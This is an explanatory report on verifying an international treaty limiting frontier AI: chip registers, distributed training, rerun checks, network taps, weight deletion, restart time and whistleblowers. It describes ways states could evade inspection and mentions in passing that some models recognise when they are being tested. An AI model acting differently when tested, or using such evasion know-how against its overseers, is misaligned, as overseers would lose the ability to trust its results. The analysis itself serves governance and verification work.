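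Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that splits a training run needing 100,000 H100s across 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to reliably help find. They think a government determined to cheat could easily afford the split even if it made training 30% more expensive. They expected split training to work at large scale based on Google's experience and small academic experiments, so in 2024 this was still partly a forecast.

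Dividing the chips also gives searchers more sites to find. If they had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the twenty. With a 1% chance per site, this falls to 18%. More sites also need more staff, any of whom might reveal the programme. Finding one site would prove the declaration false, but the other nineteen could keep running.

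Distributed training therefore weakens the main advantage of a high limit. The 80,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year would fit into 16 sites of 5,000 each, though slower links between sites might lengthen the run somewhat.

### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on chips rather than buildings, because small sites are hard to find and chips are closer to what the treaty regulates. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used. If every state had to open all its medium and large data centres, inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, some of which house classified government networks. AI's share has probably grown since, but the objection still applies to most smaller sites. Watching the factories needed to make AI chips, which Scher and Thiergart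 count at fewer than 20, is also easier than searching every building that could hold the chips.

This argument is strongest for new chips. Someone still has to search for older chips that have dropped out of the records. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring data centre construction as well as chips. They think searching for buildings could be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips were dangerous, but they do not expect the threshold to stay that high.

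Searchers could also use chip records to estimate how many chips might be hidden. If 300,000 H100-equivalents were missing, they could all be in one site of about 300 MW, which would be very hard to hide, or spread across 60 sites of 5,000 each. A thorough search could make the single large site unlikely, but it would not show whether the chips were running in many small buildings, sitting unused in a warehouse where they gave off no heat, or missing only because someone had kept poor records.

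## How could inspectors tell that known computers are not doing secret work?

Even a complete register would not show whether the declared chips are running models for customers or training a banned model. Some newer chips are specialised for running models, but MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart warns that a determined state might manage to train models on those too.

A state could reach the MIRI draft's limit in a month by secretly using about 1,000 H100s, which is only 1% of the chips at a declared site with 100,000. Inspectors therefore need chip-use verification, which shows what the declared chips have been computing without exposing the owner's models and data.

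### Four checks and six layers

Suppose a company declares that it used 5,000 H100s for a month to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, under a treaty that bans runs above 10^25. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four checks:

1. The run happened as the company described it.
2. The run followed the rules, for example on size, training data or safety tests.
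3. The known chips did no other large job that the company left out.
4. Nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere.

The first two checks test whether the declaration is correct, and the last two test whether it is complete. The fourth depends on chip records and the search for hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so inspectors cannot make up for one poor check by doing the other three well.

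Baker and colleagues also describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle perform all four checks, so if one failed, the others would still offer some protection. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

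Only the three layers that rely on people are close to ready, and nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a state trying to cheat. Features on the chip would give the clearest view, because with taps and sensors inspectors can only infer from outside what a chip is doing. But a state would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed, made or operated. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

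### Checking one training run

The company has to start keeping records before anyone asks for them. During the month of training, it saves a snapshot of the model every hour, about 700 in all. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and sends the hash to the inspectors immediately. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but if the company later changes a single number in the snapshot, the snapshot will no longer match the hash. The company also sends the inspectors hashes of its code and training data.

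The inspectors later pick some of the snapshots at random. The company loads each one, with the code and the next hour's data, into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. If the declaration is true, the cluster should arrive at the next snapshot. If a fraction *p* of the hourly segments are false, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is:

*Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

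If inspectors check 30 segments, they have a 96% chance of noticing if 10% of the segments are false, but only a 26% chance if 1% are. They would repeat about 4% of the original computing. With the same amount of computing, they could instead check 300 segments of six minutes each, which would raise the 26% chance to 95%, but the company would have to save ten times as many snapshots.

Reruns rarely match exactly, because the order in which chips add numbers slightly changes how they round them. Inspectors can either make the company control that order or allow for normal variation. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. Those experiments also tested whether a snapshot shows the expected traces of the data the model had just seen. Few researchers have tried such tests, and nobody has proved that they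 would expose every kind of false record.

Once inspectors trust the description, checking it against the rules is easier. A common rule of thumb is that the size of a training run, in FLOP, is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the company's claim. The trusted cluster can also run safety tests on the finished model.

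Reruns cover only the work in the records, so the third check has to account for all the time the chips were available:

*Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in operation − chip-hours the declared work needs*

If the site has 6,000 chips and all of them ran for 700 hours, they provided 4.2 million chip-hours. The declared run needs 3.5 million. The company has to explain the remaining 700,000 chip-hours, because they would be enough for about 10^24 FLOP.

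Power meters help to show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors can't calculate the number of operations from electricity use alone, because a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. They would first measure how fast the declared job runs on the same kind of chip and how much power it takes. They would then look for chips that used more power than the job needs, a job that took suspiciously long, or a pattern of power use that doesn't match the job.

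As with the balance at a nuclear reprocessing plant, the same percentage error can hide a larger amount at a larger site. If the estimate of what the declared work needs has a standard error of 5%, inspectors can reliably detect an omission of about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at this site. At a fully used site with 100,000 chips, the same error would let more than 10^25 FLOP go unnoticed in a month. Inspectors therefore can't enforce a low limit at the largest sites through power accounting alone, though they could still detect a run of 10^27 FLOP.

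Network taps would provide a second measurement. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes placing a group of chips inside a guarded perimeter and tapping every connection that crosses it. The taps would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, and the company would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick a stretch of traffic, and the company would have to produce it and show that the declared work explains it.

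*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a device. Tapping a cluster is harder when it is training models than when it is running them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps must sample the very fast links inside it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple optical splitters can do this.

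These measurements are of little use if someone can move the equipment unobserved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to be continuous. Cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits, as they do at nuclear plants. Cankaya proposes continuously recording who enters and which devices they touch, and inspecting a random sample of the equipment.

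### A data centre that both sides trust

To rerun the work, inspectors need the company's model, code and data on a computer they trust, and few owners would hand these to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The company would send its encrypted data there. The centre would confirm that the data matched the earlier hashes, run the inspectors' tests, which could also stay secret, and release only the results.

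The hashes could come from the chips themselves or from new devices in the network. Some leading chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Harack and colleagues suggest using both the chips and the network devices, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

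Cankaya would rather put a small audit room inside each data centre, so that not even encrypted secrets leave the building. It would hold at least three sets of computers, each trusted by a different party (the owner, the inspectors and a third party). All would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the room unless their results matched. He doubts that rivals can ever build one complex chip that both trust, because nuclear researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics.

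A single shared centre would be easier to guard than dozens of audit rooms, but it would put many companies' secrets in one place. States might accept it for commercial models but refuse to send it anything from their military sites.

### Switching chips off

The MIRI draft's fallback is to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. This is much easier to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips draw almost no power, rather than interpret a complicated pattern of power use. They could do this with existing meters, cameras and seals on the power supply.

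The drawback is that the owner can't use the chips. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 idle H100s would be $300 million of unused hardware. Limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips might be a cheaper compromise. MIRI points out that large training runs need very fast connections, so the limit could hinder them while still letting the chips do smaller jobs.

Chips could also slow themselves down unless they regularly received digital approval. But this would need tamper-proof hardware that does not exist yet, and whoever gave the approvals would have power over a rival's computers. Some designs would therefore require several parties to approve any use of that power.

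### Tests, costs and timetables

| Method | Maturity | Cost | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Usable now | Mostly labour | Almost immediate |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, effectiveness unclear | Relatively low | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | In use | No estimate | None needed |
| Switching chips off | Usable now with inspectors on site | Lost computing | Almost immediate |
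| Security features on chips | Basic versions exist, probably too weak against a state | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s | Several years for new features |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps exist, treaty versions are designs | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Perhaps several months |
| Power and other sensors | Laboratory tests | Up to one sensor per chip | Perhaps several months |
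| Reruns | Small demonstrations | About 4% of the computing in the example, plus a trusted cluster | No separate estimate |
| Jointly verified data centre | Proposal | Unknown | A few years |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months covers designing, building and installing devices outside the chip. It seems optimistic for anything beyond the first few sites. Baker and colleagues think accurate measurements may need a device for every chip, or millions in total, and that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues themselves judge that rules on data centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

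Cankaya's cost figures are targets. For the 5,000 H100s in the example, worth about $150 million, they come to between $1.5 million and $15 million. Some of the parts are already on the market. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt trading network.

The tests from 2026 are still small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies how physical signals could identify a chip's work. Measurements on one chip are a useful start, but they can't show how many false alarms inspectors would face in a building with thousands of chips doing different jobs.

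Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of a small model with four billion parameters, including its rounding errors, although his software is not yet efficient. Amodo Design has begun testing whether inspectors can confirm that a computer's memory is empty. The inspectors would fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of that data at unpredictable moments.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace trusted computers. They let an owner prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. One system took 803 seconds on an older Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 tokens. The chip would normally complete that pass in under a second. This is far too slow to check everything, but one chip could produce 300 such proofs in about three days.

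### Why running a model is harder to police

Large training runs are conspicuous because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. A trained model may need only a few chips, which can run it in short, separate jobs. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They expect small-scale use to fall within the margin of error of power sensors, and think staff are unlikely to expose it because few people need to be involved. Only chip features and network taps might reveal it.

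Random checks are also less reassuring for detecting banned uses of a model than for detecting banned training. If inspectors check 10,000 random requests to a service and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of its requests break the rules. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that could still mean 30,000 violations a day, which might be enough for a small team using a model for restricted research. A banned training run would take up a larger share of a site's work than 0.03% unless the site were enormous.

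The second of the four checks also becomes harder. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but to tell whether a model is helping with forbidden research, they have to understand its answers. Cankaya thinks the use of a permitted model for forbidden work is the hardest violation to detect. He expects inspectors to need AI systems that read the sampled requests inside the audit room. Hausenloy and Li have built an early AI inspector, but they demonstrated it on the easier task of judging from data such as power and temperature whether chips were training or running a model.

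MIRI thinks inspectors may still be able to monitor every copy of a model if its weights stay in a few data centres and nobody can steal them. Inspectors would then at least know which computers to watch.

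## Could a state prove that it has stopped the research and given up the models?

A state that says it has abandoned a covert programme is claiming that it has handed over the chips or put them under monitoring, that its staff now do other work, that the research has ended, and that no copy of the models remains. Inspectors could check the claim about chips fairly well, the one about staff roughly, and the one about research only in part. Nobody yet knows how to check that every copy of a model is gone.

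Chips are the easiest to verify because inspectors can match serial numbers with sales records, then watch workers destroy the chips or confirm that they stay switched off. However, the state may still have chips it never showed the inspectors.

The MIRI draft would let inspectors track the jobs of people who used to do banned research. Scher and colleagues compare this with the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. But an engineer who moves to a hospital software company still knows how to train a frontier model and could explain it to a new team. No state can destroy that knowledge the way South Africa could melt down its bomb uranium.

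### Why deleting a model proves so little

Suppose a state wants to give up a model, so it erases the drives in its data centre and clears the memory of every chip while inspectors watch. If the memory test that Amodo Design is developing works, the inspectors could confirm that these machines are empty, but they still could not tell whether copies exist elsewhere.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save snapshots. Saving one every hour for a month would leave about 700, and the last few would be almost as good as the finished model. The weights of one of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would take less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

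Tamper-proof logs kept from the first day of training would help, but they would not prove that the state had kept no copy of the model. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use. Barnett points out that the developer could do this far more easily than an outside thief, because it has the chips in its own building. Someone could also have taken a copy before monitoring began.

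Other states would therefore have to assume that a copy might exist and watch the computers that could run it. This is much harder than preventing training, because running a model takes so few chips. Barnett concludes that governments should stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and classes creating one as almost impossible to reverse.

A state could instead keep the model and remove its dangerous knowledge through further training, known as unlearning. Inspectors could rerun part of that training to check that it took place. Scher and Thiergart judged existing techniques insufficient and thought adequate ones might take one to five years to develop. Even a perfect technique would change only the copy that the state presented and leave any hidden copies intact.

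### How long would a restart take?

Almost any state that once had an advanced programme could start again, because the know-how survives and a copy of the model may too. So it is more useful to assess how long a restart would take and whether others would notice in time to respond.

Nuclear diplomats already try to keep the remaining steps to a bomb slow and visible, because a country with civilian enrichment plants can lawfully own much of what it needs for one. The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with centrifuges but aimed to keep it at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes the same approach for AI. A treaty would set its limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a specified time to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones.

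The essay acknowledges an important weakness in the comparison. A capable model speeds up work on its successor, whereas owning enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The closer the permitted models are to the danger level, the faster a cheat could reach it, and the harder it is to predict how long that would take. The essay therefore asks for a margin of two to three years, so that even a bad overestimate would leave governments about one year to react.

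Its author also believes that AI systems that improve themselves without human help are only one or two years away. If that is right, freezing today's best models would leave too little time, and the author suggests destroying the weights of the most advanced ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6. That could set everyone back only to the level of the best published models, which the author puts six to eight months behind. These are one person's guesses. The proposal also depends on verified deletion, because a state that secretly kept a copy would gain a head start over those that complied.

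Restart time can shrink even while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress had come from copying the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as it catches up.

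Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The speed of research therefore doubles each year. By the 24th month, the follower would need 5.74 months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The general point is more reliable than these estimates. If permitted chips keep accumulating, a treaty that gave enough warning when it was signed may not do so two years later.

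Negotiators could slow a restart by limiting chip production, which the MIRI draft would allow its Executive Council to do. They could also destroy the existing chips and close the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against this because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep using today's AI. Because the chips would remain, a state with 100,000 H100s in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, although nobody knows how much longer it would need to build something dangerous.

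### How much research needs only a few chips?

Restart time also depends on what researchers can discover in secret. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, it uses the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

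Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have made about half of the improvements. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so many experiments of this kind would not need a hidden data centre. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

These estimates cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, secret work at the leading companies and all post-training, so the inventors probably used more compute than the catalogue shows. But researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop new ideas roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, the typical new idea in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a limit on chips would slow research more than it would have in the past.

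The main reply is that a good result in a small experiment does not show that an idea will work at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Aaron Scher published in June 2026, cites industry researchers who say that many such ideas fail in larger models. A covert project would therefore have to test its ideas at scale, which takes more chips and makes the project easier to detect.

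*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that the improvements they did not test contribute less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, for example, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

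This suggests that a team limited to small experiments would progress more slowly than the headline figures imply. But Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, with up to 29 million parameters, and extrapolated to large ones. Small teams also still matter. The transformer, the study's best example, brought its largest benefits at scale, yet its inventors found it with very little hardware.

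The bias towards large models may also come partly from what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that work well in small runs instead, so a treaty could encourage the kind of research that is hardest to detect.

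### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The second is a known, generally law-abiding organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has the skills to do banned research and could hide it among permitted work. The third is a rogue academic or small group, which would probably make slow progress unless it found a completely new approach.

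Inspectors could station someone at OpenAI, but they would have to find a secret state project before they could station anyone there. Scher therefore sorts his 28 verification mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Easier to start | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, intelligence, interviews | Lie detectors are unreliable, and searches need the host's cooperation |
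| Declared organisations | 12 | Signed statements, record-keeping, auditors | Inspectors need AI reviewers that nobody can fool |
| Declared chips | 5 | Filters that companies already apply to AI use | Nobody can yet prove that such checks cover every chip |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies | State spies can probably defeat that security |

Five of the 28 measures are not verification in the usual sense. One is for national leaders to declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even when done under orders. Most of the others have precedents elsewhere, but no treaty has applied any of them to AI research. Some of the precedents are also untested. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since the 1990s, but no state has ever requested one.

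For declared organisations, Scher puts most hope in automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and alert human inspectors only when it found a likely violation. This would protect trade secrets and could cover far more material than people could read. But the inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

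In a related check, inspectors compare the code for every large training run with a list of known methods, which could make a hidden laboratory less useful. Suppose a covert team finds a better training method on 50 secret chips. The largest clusters are all declared, so to use the method on a large scale, the team has to disguise the job as permitted training there. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code, that is evidence that someone has done banned research. The check fails if the team has enough secret chips to do the large run itself.

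Inspectors could also test new models for abilities that the declared compute and methods can't explain. Such tests can raise suspicion but not prove a violation. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and some models can now recognise when someone is testing them.

All of these checks require a definition of banned research, which Scher leaves open. The MIRI draft would permit medical and industrial applications, but a new way to train a medical model might also make general-purpose AI more capable.

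Legal bans alone could still stop much of the research. Scher guesses that making frontier AI work a crime would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. This estimate is informal, and it gives little reason to expect compliance from a government that runs the banned project itself.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

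Scher and colleagues reached their estimate of 5,000 technical staff by adding up the people credited for six well-known models, 2,708 in total, and roughly doubling that figure to allow for companies that publish no names. For the smaller group that matters most, they cite David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Wider definitions give much larger numbers, such as the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

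Inspectors could manage numbers like these. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take 50 teams, if each did one interview a day for 200 days. Interviewing 50,000 people would take 500 teams. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit many leading researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing their absence.

These counts are useful only while people do most of the research. In June 2026 Scher said that people were still important to AI research but that this would probably change within several years. He expected AI systems to do a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. *AI breakout time* argued in September that GPT-6 could not yet improve itself unaided but would greatly speed up progress towards a system that could.

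These are informed judgements rather than measurements of how much research AI can do without human help. Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of chips for experiments would limit automated research.

If AI systems can do the research, a covert project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few people. Suppose one copy runs on eight H100s. A hidden stock of 1,000 could then run up to 125 copies continuously, though the project would need some of the chips for experiments. Inspectors would have few human researchers to interview and few job changes to notice. Automation would help verification in one respect, because inspectors could record everything a declared AI system does without invading anyone's privacy.

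Scher therefore wants a treaty to stop developers from creating such systems. He suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But he acknowledges that no test can yet establish the most a model can do. The limit on code would also come too late for models that already exist.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and resident auditors

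Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Under the MIRI draft, an employee, official or supplier could report a violation anonymously to the Technical Body or to another government. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to such reports, and revealing the whistleblower's identity without good reason would break the treaty. Other parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange a safe route out. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT has no comparable protection.

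Money might persuade some people to report a secret programme. America's Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A state might never pay a fine for its secret programme, so the treaty's members would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

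The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has a 63% chance of being reported that year. With 100 people the chance is about 10%, and with ten it is 1%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar point about training spread over tens of thousands of small sites, which would need many technicians to maintain. A small automated laboratory would need few staff, so it would be less likely to be reported.

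A secret service would also choose people it trusts and watch them closely, so their real chance of reporting may be far lower. Biopreparat kept its true scale secret for about fifteen years despite its large staff.

Inspectors could seek out former colleagues instead of waiting for someone to volunteer information. They could ask each one separately what they worked on, when a project ended and who took over the equipment, then compare the answers with staff lists and computer logs. The MIRI draft would allow an official from the researcher's own country to observe the interview, to prevent mistreatment, but in a dictatorship the researcher would then know that the government was listening. Researchers might answer more frankly abroad, but only if their families could leave too.

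Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected organisations, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the MIRI draft, they would come from the United States and China. They could read research plans, attend meetings and ask why a team had used more computing than its project seemed to need. Deceiving them every day would be harder for a company than preparing for an annual visit. But the auditors might learn trade secrets that their own governments wanted, and they could work only at organisations they knew about.

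Evidence from witnesses would be weakest in closed countries, where a secret programme would be easiest to hide. An engineer at a Chinese military laboratory would take a much greater risk by speaking out than an American engineer who talked to a journalist or a member of Congress. China might therefore reasonably feel more confident about American compliance than the United States could about China's, even if both were honest. A rival's intelligence service could also invent a witness to get inspectors into a sensitive site.

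Whistleblowers and their relatives would bear most of the danger. The MIRI draft bans retaliation, but the Executive Council would decide whether a state had broken that rule, and the accused state might sit on the council. The whistleblower could be in prison before the council reached a decision. Asylum helps only those who get out of the country, and relatives who stay behind remain at risk.

Scher warns that tracking AI scientists through lists, interviews and monitoring software could also help a government persecute critics or suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower channels much less open to such abuse than most of the other mechanisms, which is a good reason to set them up first.

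## How could a state disclose a classified programme without giving away its secrets?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep much of their AI work secret for reasons unrelated to cheating on a treaty. To declare this work, a government would have to convince a rival that the work breaks no rules, without revealing what the computers do or where they are vulnerable. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem for a century, and it has prevented agreements that would have benefited both sides.

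### Why honest states turn inspectors away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

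Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as:

*[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Suppose the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the rival can react is λ = 0.2, the two sides save S = 5 by having a deal, a successful cheat would gain G = 10, and trying costs k = 0.2. The rival then needs at least a 20% chance (τ) of noticing an effort that has not yet succeeded. If G doubles to 20, it needs at least a 70% chance.

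The host can also safely show only so much. At some point inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming, than keep the deal. Suppose inspections reach that point when they have a 50% chance of detecting cheating. In the first case, the two sides can agree on any chance of detection between 20% and 50%. In the second, any inspection thorough enough for one side would reveal too much to be safe for the other, so the deal fails although both want it. An AI treaty that holds everyone far below what a cheat could build makes G large, so it needs especially intrusive inspections.

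Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. Yet the great powers limited their battleships, since spies and newspapers could follow the building of these ships without any inspection. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly when they tried to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the service that protected him, while the CIA reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting a coup. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

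The verification model is based on the assumption that enough access will always expose cheating. This is reasonable for battleships but not for AI, because no amount of access can prove that a state has kept no copy of a model's weights. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises a different objection, that espionage matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

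### Two tests for a shared data centre

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies, several of them in more than one period, by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they might learn more secrets along the way when a country uses the technology more widely.

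| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements faced few information problems | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Satellites after 1970, drones, cyber weapons: no agreements |

"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspecting it could expose other secrets. Biotechnology is one of five technologies there, and the only one with an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also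 sabotage it, and the American government would not let Soviet inspectors close enough to its satellites to tell the difference.

Now suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Companies rent 70,000, intelligence agencies use 20,000 and the armed forces use 10,000. This data centre does badly on both tests. A banned training run looks much like a permitted one from outside, so inspectors would want usage logs, network traffic or details of the work itself. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that this information could also show how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work.

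Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to control military AI will fail for these reasons, and suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, also rejects treating AI as a weapon that governments can count and limit.

These arguments are stronger against limits on AI in general than against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips at one site or across linked sites. Daley places such computing somewhere between missiles in fixed silos and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe's study excluded components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test a treaty on chips.

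States can also make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from the rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. A government could similarly move its 30,000 secret chips out of the shared data centre, so that inspectors could examine the other 70,000 closely. But military and commercial AI are becoming more entangled. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the weapons maker Anduril works with OpenAI, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

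### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting secret places. Any member may demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours, a much weaker veto than the one in the MIRI draft. Only specially designated inspectors may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

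The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access to protect its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

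These rules would need major changes for AI. Logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors had come to check. The timetable is also too slow. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Chemists may still find traces of a nerve agent after those five days, but an operator could erase a data centre's drives and remove many of the chips in that time.

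No member has requested a challenge inspection. The United States, for example, accused Iran for years of violating the convention but never requested one. An accuser risks exposing its sources, provoking a request to inspect its own sites and, if the inspectors find nothing, clearing a state it still believes is guilty. Members have preferred quieter methods, and UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with resolving a range of problems through measures such as informal clarification and technical help. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Because no member has requested one, managed access has never been tested in the hardest case, a hostile inspection of a secret military site, although the OPCW has rehearsed challenge inspections with willing hosts.

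### Confirming a weapon without revealing its design

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty provides a better practical example. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them at its own factories. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. American negotiators therefore proposed a sensor at one missile factory, which would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman consider this narrower arrangement essential to the deal, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

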